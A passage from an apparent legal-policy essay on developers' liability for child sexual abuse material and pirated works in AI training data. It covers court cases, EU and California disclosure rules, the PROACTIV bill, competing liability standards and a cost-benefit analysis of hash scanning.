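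A ruling in favour of Apple may matter more to the negligence claims. In July, a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Apple had been negligent in using less effective tools to detect CSAM (Swift, 2026). She said she had no choice under Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. xAI could make a similar argument about failing to detect illegal posts on X. The argument would be weaker for training, because copying those posts into a dataset and building a product from them are the company's own acts. In the March complaint, the lawyers seem to anticipate this defence, since they stress that a generated image is the model's creation and not the user's.

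### Why the cases that reach court are unusual

The table gives the highest state of mind that each record reasonably supports. For undecided cases, it gives what the plaintiffs would need to prove.

| Developer or compiler | State of mind | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, illegal links in general | Recklessness | Admitted that some might remain; no court has ruled on it |
| LAION, the caption reported in 2022 | Negligence in following it up | LAION's reply is public; when it first saw the report is unclear |
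| Google, LAION-400M | Actual knowledge of pornography and slurs, but not of particular files | Admitted |
| Midjourney, copyrighted pictures | Constructive knowledge, probably actual | Holz admitted not seeking consent |
| Anthropic, pirated books | Actual knowledge of the source | Found by a judge; no verdict on willfulness |
| Meta, pirated books | Actual knowledge of the source | Internal messages; training held to be fair use |
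| OpenAI, LibGen data | Undecided | Deletion admitted; reasons disputed |
| Stability AI, CSAM in training data | Actual knowledge | Alleged; the public evidence better fits awareness of a risk |
| xAI, CSAM in training data | Actual knowledge | Alleged, with little public detail |

Actual knowledge is probably far more common in this table than among developers as a whole. Suppose 10 of 100 developers knowingly used a pirate library and the other 90 only crawled the web. If plaintiffs sue half of the first group and one in thirty of the second, they sue eight companies, five of which knew. Someone who studied only the lawsuits would conclude that most developers knew what they were taking, when only a tenth did.

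Plaintiffs have good reasons to choose that way. An author can look up a book in the catalogue of a known pirate library, but nobody outside a company can look up a photograph in its private crawl. Lawyers paid a share of the winnings also prefer rich defendants and registered works, which bring statutory damages. Anna's parents could not offer them a registered photograph or proof that a developer had copied it.

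Internal messages usually become public only if a case lasts long enough for a judge to order the defendant to produce them. Companies with damaging messages have more reason to settle before a verdict, as Anthropic did before a jury could consider willfulness. Staff at other companies can also read about "excise-libgen" in the news and decide to discuss such things by phone. An empty record may therefore mean that nobody knew, or that the people who knew avoided writing it down.

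Marcus Rogers, who studies digital forensics at Purdue University, told 404 Media that "companies just don't want to know". Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist at San José State University, thought companies probably ignored the problem because they had no solution to it. Both explanations are plausible, but better tools would address only the second. A company that doesn't want to know needs a reason to look. Court records are a poor guide to which explanation is more common, because a company that never looked leaves very little evidence for a plaintiff to find.

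## Duties to check and disclose, and how much inquiry to demand

The European Union and California now require developers that offer AI models there to publish a summary of their training data. Neither law requires developers to search the data for anything, so a company can truthfully complete its summary without ever having looked for illegal images.

### What the European form asks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including the models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the model free of charge. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the official form. Developers report how much text, sound and imagery they used by choosing from three broad ranges, then list their sources.

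A developer that scraped the web itself must name its crawlers, say when they ran and how they treated robots.txt files and paywalls, and describe the kinds of websites they visited. It must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that downloaded a public dataset can disclose less. It must give the dataset's name and a link if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and otherwise needs only a general description.

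LAION-5B would come under the lighter rule, as Common Crawl's snapshots do. This matters little to outsiders if the developer used a whole public list, because they can search the list themselves. But a developer that used part of a list only has to describe in general terms how it chose rows, so outsiders can't tell which ones it kept.

Anna's parents would learn almost nothing from these summaries, since a family blog is almost certainly too small to be in the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular site. But developers don't have to answer, and the parents would have to write to each one.

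The form has one box for illegal material, where the developer gives a "general description" of the measures it took to avoid or remove it. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" if the data is likely to include illegal content, and CSAM is its first example of such content. Its examples of suitable measures are blacklists, keywords and classifiers. Developers do not have to state which hash lists they used, when they used them or how many matches they found. In 2022, LAION could have completed this box by describing its CLIP filters alone.

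The form requires a developer to describe the copyright opt-out signals it honoured and, where relevant, those honoured by whoever compiled the datasets it used. The form has no equivalent question about a compiler's checks for illegal content.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will check whether developers have filled in the form properly, but not whether they used a particular work or picture. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The office prefers to start with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", although it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's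 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. They may also omit information that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they explain the gaps. This concession helps a company that kept poor records in 2022 more than one that kept good records.

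A newer part of the Act may do more to make developers filter training data. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that generate CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rule covers what a system produces, but a developer worried about its model's output has a practical reason to check the training data.

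### California's twelve questions

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code lists twelve things a developer must post on its website, none of them about illegal material. They include the sources or owners of its datasets, roughly how many items the datasets contain, when the developer collected them, whether it paid for them and whether it cleaned them.

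Two of the questions are less probing than they sound. One is whether the data includes anything under copyright, and the answer is yes for any crawl of the web. The other is whether it includes personal information as California's privacy law defines it. That definition excludes much publicly available information, so a developer could arguably answer "no" about a crawl full of names and faces.

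An earlier draft of the law would have required a description of each dataset. Legislators replaced that with a "high-level summary", according to the California law firm ECJ, partly because a company's choice of datasets may itself be a trade secret. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI posted a statement saying its data comes from public material, partners, users, human trainers and AI-generated text or images, and that it began collecting around 2018. A photographer could not use that statement to find out whether OpenAI had used a particular picture. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

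xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that California is taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning roughly information that helps customers choose a product, so the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from a summary.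 He was unimpressed by the objection that "dataset" was undefined, since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, after both sides had produced evidence.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force meanwhile.

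Even if xAI wins, the law could still require developers to check their data, because scanning files for known abuse images is not speech. A win would make it harder to require them to publish what their scans found, though the trade-secret argument against publishing those results is much weaker. A rival might learn something from xAI's list of sources, but it would gain nothing from hearing that xAI had found and deleted, say, 400 illegal pictures.

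### A promise by ten companies

In April 2024, four months after the Stanford report, ten companies signed up to Safety by Design, a set of child-safety principles. Thorn ran the project with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* lists the ten as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, and says that Invoke joined later.

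Amazon describes its part as a commitment to "responsibly source and safeguard" its training datasets, and says it therefore scans public web data for known CSAM before training. That goes further than either disclosure law requires, but the companies made the promise voluntarily and face no set penalty for breaking it. Thorn planned to hold them to it by publishing progress reports, briefing policymakers and working with standards bodies, which could eventually lead to outside audits.

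The promise still has some legal weight, both with the FTC and as evidence of what the industry regards as ordinary care. Thorn doesn't name xAI among the companies that made the promise, so the people suing xAI over Grok can't accuse it of breaking it. They can, however, point out that most of xAI's main competitors made the promise. It is poor evidence of what Stability should have done in 2022, because Stability made it two years later.

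### The PROACTIV bill

Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* in July 2025, which would give American developers official instructions for scanning training data.

Section 2 limits the bill to datasets gathered with crawlers or scrapers to train AI, and to two groups. "Developers" make an AI system commercially available, whether or not they seek a profit. "Data collectors" specialise in gathering or preparing large amounts of training data. LAION would probably be a data collector. David Thiel, who led the Stanford audit that found the problem, would probably have been neither, so the bill offers nothing to outsiders like him.

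Section 3 gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, a year to publish a framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in these datasets. NIST would have to consult the public and work with other organisations, including NCMEC and the Justice Department. The National Science Foundation would support research into better methods. The framework would be voluntary, and nothing in the section requires NCMEC or anyone else to give developers access to a hash list.

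As a reward for checking, Section 4(a) provides that "no cause of action shall lie" against a developer or data collector for detecting, removing or reporting CSAM in line with the framework. It does not obviously protect a developer from a suit over downloading the images in the first place, or over training on images that the scan missed.

It may not protect the developer from prosecution either. "Cause of action" normally means the grounds for a civil lawsuit, and a cautious lawyer worries most about a criminal charge of possession. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes broader protection, saying that the bill would keep companies acting in good faith from being "legally punished for accidentally handling CSAM". If the senators want that result, they should name the possession offence in the bill's text.

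Section 4(b) removes the protection from anyone who acted with intentional misconduct, actual malice, reckless disregard of a substantial risk of injury, or gross negligence, which roughly means an extreme lack of care. It also excludes anyone who produces CSAM. Ordinary carelessness is still protected. For example, a developer who followed the framework but mistakenly reported a harmless family photograph would be protected if the website's owner sued. A company that kept sending in unreviewed flags after learning that nearly all of them were wrong might not be. Section 4(c) does not change the existing duty to report.

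Cornyn's announcement also cites the count of "AI-related" reports, which Amazon's scans of its training data had inflated. The mistake barely weakens the case for the bill, since a large volume of unchecked reports from scraped data is a good reason to have a framework.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

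### Four standards

CHILD USA's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM* cites the legal status of using real CSAM in training data as an example of unclear legislation. Lawmakers could settle the matter by making developers liable only for material they know about, requiring reasonable inquiry, protecting developers who run specified checks, or imposing strict liability.

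Take three developers that each trained on a billion unfiltered web pictures, of which about 380 would be on the hash lists at the rate LAION measured. A woman learns that all three collections include photographs of her abuse as a child, and she sues for money. The outcome depends on the standard:

| Standard | Developer never scanned | Developer scanned against one short list and found nothing | Developer scanned against all the main lists and missed an unlisted picture |
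|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level knowledge | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Reasonable inquiry | Liable | Depends on whether it could have got a longer list | Not liable |
| Safe harbour for specified checks | No protection | Protected only if the rules accept that list | Protected |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Holding developers liable only for specific items they know about protects anyone who handles more material than they can read, which was the bookseller's argument in *Smith v. California*. The standard is also easy to follow, since a developer that learns of an illegal file can delete it. But a company can escape liability by never scanning its data. Outsiders can supply the missing knowledge, as Human Rights Watch did when it sent LAION the links to children's photographs in its dataset, but only if they can inspect the data. The standard would therefore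 be hardest on compilers who publish their data.

A duty of reasonable inquiry covers a company where nobody ever raised the subject, while criminal law does not hold such a company liable. The duty also becomes stricter as tools improve, without any change to the law. A developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors didn't scan either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. According to Cornyn's announcement, many AI companies do not screen their data, and *T.J. Hooper* is a good answer to any company that uses this as an excuse.

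The main worry about this standard is hindsight. Jurors who have just heard from a survivor may think almost any missed check was unreasonable, and a developer can't know beforehand how much checking is enough. A large company can insure itself against that risk, but a group of volunteers might stop publishing datasets. Courts judge doctors and engineers in much the same way and can work out which tools existed on a given date, which is some reassurance to developers who have lawyers but not much to volunteers.

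A safe harbour deals with the uncertainty by naming the checks in advance, which also gives lawyers less reason to advise clients not to look. But developers will run only the listed checks, even if the list is poor. A rule written in 2022 might have accepted a check against the IWF's hashes alone, which would have missed nearly everything LAION later found. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring current hash lists from several organisations, letting the protection expire after a fixed period, and making developers test their scanners on harmless planted files.

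But a safe harbour only attracts developers who would be liable without it. If developers are liable only for items they know about, a developer that never scans its data is already safe and doesn't need the protection. PROACTIV has this problem, so it would remove one deterrent to scanning but give developers little incentive to scan.

Strict liability is the simplest standard for the victim, because she would not have to prove what anyone knew from records that only the developer holds. The developer chose to scrape, hopes to profit from it and can buy insurance, while the victim had no say in it. Unlike a safe harbour, strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for images that are not on any list, because it must pay for every image it misses.

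However, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a picture that nobody could have identified. This is arguably a cost of doing business, as it already is in copyright law, provided the penalty is money and not prison.

That answer is convincing on fairness, but it doesn't solve the problem of secrecy. A victim can sue only if she finds out that a developer has her picture. Strict liability would therefore fall mostly on open compilers like LAION and give everyone else another reason to keep their data private.

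For known CSAM, the most workable rule is probably a civil duty of reasonable inquiry, with a safe harbour that specifies how much checking is enough. Prison would remain for people who knew the material was in their data or deliberately avoided finding out.

### What a scan is worth

Learned Hand later reduced reasonable care to a piece of rough arithmetic. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

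B < P × L.

Assume a full scan costs the developer with a billion pictures $200,000, including an engineer, a lawyer, computing and the review of flagged files. Assume also that it catches three-quarters of the 380 listed images, or about 285, and that these show 95 victims.

American law suggests two values for the loss to each victim. A federal court must order anyone convicted of possessing such images to pay each victim at least $3,000, and a victim who sues can claim $150,000 without proving her losses. For 95 victims, the total is $285,000 or about $14 million. If copying the pictures is certain to cause that loss, the scan is worth its cost at either value.

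The hard question is whether copying causes the loss. Courts accept that a victim suffers when people keep and look at pictures of her abuse, but possibly no one will ever look at a file in a training set. If the harm comes only from a leak or from what the model later produces, P could be well below 100%. The scan is still worthwhile if P is above about 1.4% on the higher figure, or above 70% on the lower one. A developer who argues that scanning is not worth the money therefore has to argue that a victim suffers little or nothing when a company copies her pictures.

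Reviewing flagged items by hand is a separate precaution that saves NCMEC staff from having to do the same sorting with less information. It did not make Amazon's model cleaner, because Amazon removed all of its roughly 1.1 million flagged items before training. At ten seconds an item, reviewing them all would take about 3,050 hours, or two weeks for forty people. At an assumed $40 an hour, that would cost $122,000, or about $28 for each of the 4,376 items that Amazon confirmed. It is fairer for the company that created the flags to pay for this work than for NCMEC to do so.

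The arithmetic leaves out the strain on the reviewers and puts a monetary value on a child's suffering. It also shows why legal protection matters. The risk of prosecution for looking is part of B, so a law that removed it would strengthen the duty to scan.

### Size and subject

On the same assumptions, a laboratory with 10 million random pictures would have about four listed images. A scan would catch three of them, which together might show one victim. Spending $200,000 on that scan is hard to justify. But if the pictures came from LAION-5B, the laboratory could delete every row that is missing from LAION's cleaned list, which might take an afternoon and cost $500. If copying is harmful in itself, that is worth doing even on the lower figure. So small developers should have a cheaper duty rather than a complete exemption.

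The number of pictures alone is a poor guide to how much checking to demand. NudeNet was far smaller than LAION-5B, but abuse images were much more common in it. A student who scrapes pornography sites to build a similar dataset has more reason to run a full scan than a company with a billion ordinary pictures.

Private and copyrighted material calls for different checks. Searching captions for "passport", or web addresses for the big photo agencies, takes almost no effort, so even a small developer has little excuse for not doing it. Removing every picture with a face would destroy much of the collection's value, so a developer building a general image model could reasonably decline to do that.

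Hand's formula is least useful for dangerous biology. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* cost roughly $210,000, counting the earlier project that supplied its documents. That spending would be justified if it removed a one in 48 million chance of causing a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, but nobody can estimate a probability that small. The burden also includes any vaccine research the model could have helped with if its data had not been filtered. The filter still looks like a sensible precaution at this price, but a developer could not honestly claim to have used the formula to show that.

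### Who should check, and when they can rely on others

A single scan by a dataset's compiler serves every developer who uses the dataset. If a hundred developers each spent $200,000 to scan it themselves, they would spend $20 million to find mostly the same pictures. A volunteer group may not have $200,000, but a company that sponsors a dataset and then trains on it, as Stability AI did with LAION-5B, is a good candidate to pay for the scan.

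The developer can't leave everything to the compiler, because links change and its own copy may contain files that the compiler never saw. It can reasonably rely on a compiler's assurance if:

- the compiler names the lists it used and gives the date and the number of matches;
- the developer has confirmed by hash that it holds the same files;
- nobody has since published evidence that the check failed.

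A developer would not be entitled to rely on LAION's 2021 statement, which said the data had been filtered but offered no guarantees. It could rely on LAION's 2024 account of its hash check, at least for a while. If a developer downloads the cleaned list and some of the files no longer match it, the developer should scan those files or discard them.

Hosts and fine-tuners can do less. Someone who hosts a table of links can ask the compiler what was checked, and act quickly when an entry is reported. A fine-tuner usually has no access to the original training data, so its duty is mostly to read what the developer published and scan any pictures it adds.

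A duty to check training data against hash lists of known child sexual abuse material is fair only if developers can use those lists. LAION had to wait for its first list even with the whole field watching, and an unknown student might wait longer. Child-protection organisations have good reason not to give their lists to everyone who asks, but they could instead accept a developer's hashes and report which ones match. Until such a service is open to small developers, one that asked for access, kept a record of the refusal and ran the less demanding checks should not count as careless.

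The date of a check matters because the lists keep growing. A picture that nobody had reported in 2022 may be on a list by 2026, so a clean scan shows only that the files matched nothing on the lists that day. A developer that has kept its hashes can check again with little work, since it only has to compare them with the new entries. It would be reasonable to do this before each training run, and every six months while the developer keeps the files. The EU already expects developers to update their summaries every six months if they keep training a model on new data.

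If a later check finds illegal images in data that a developer has already used, the developer should delete the files, report them if the law requires it, and leave them out of the next model. Retraining the current model is a much larger demand. It can cost millions of dollars, and removing a few hundred pictures from a billion would probably not change what the model can produce. A victim may still want the model destroyed, and her claim is much stronger if the developer skipped a scan that would have found her pictures before training.
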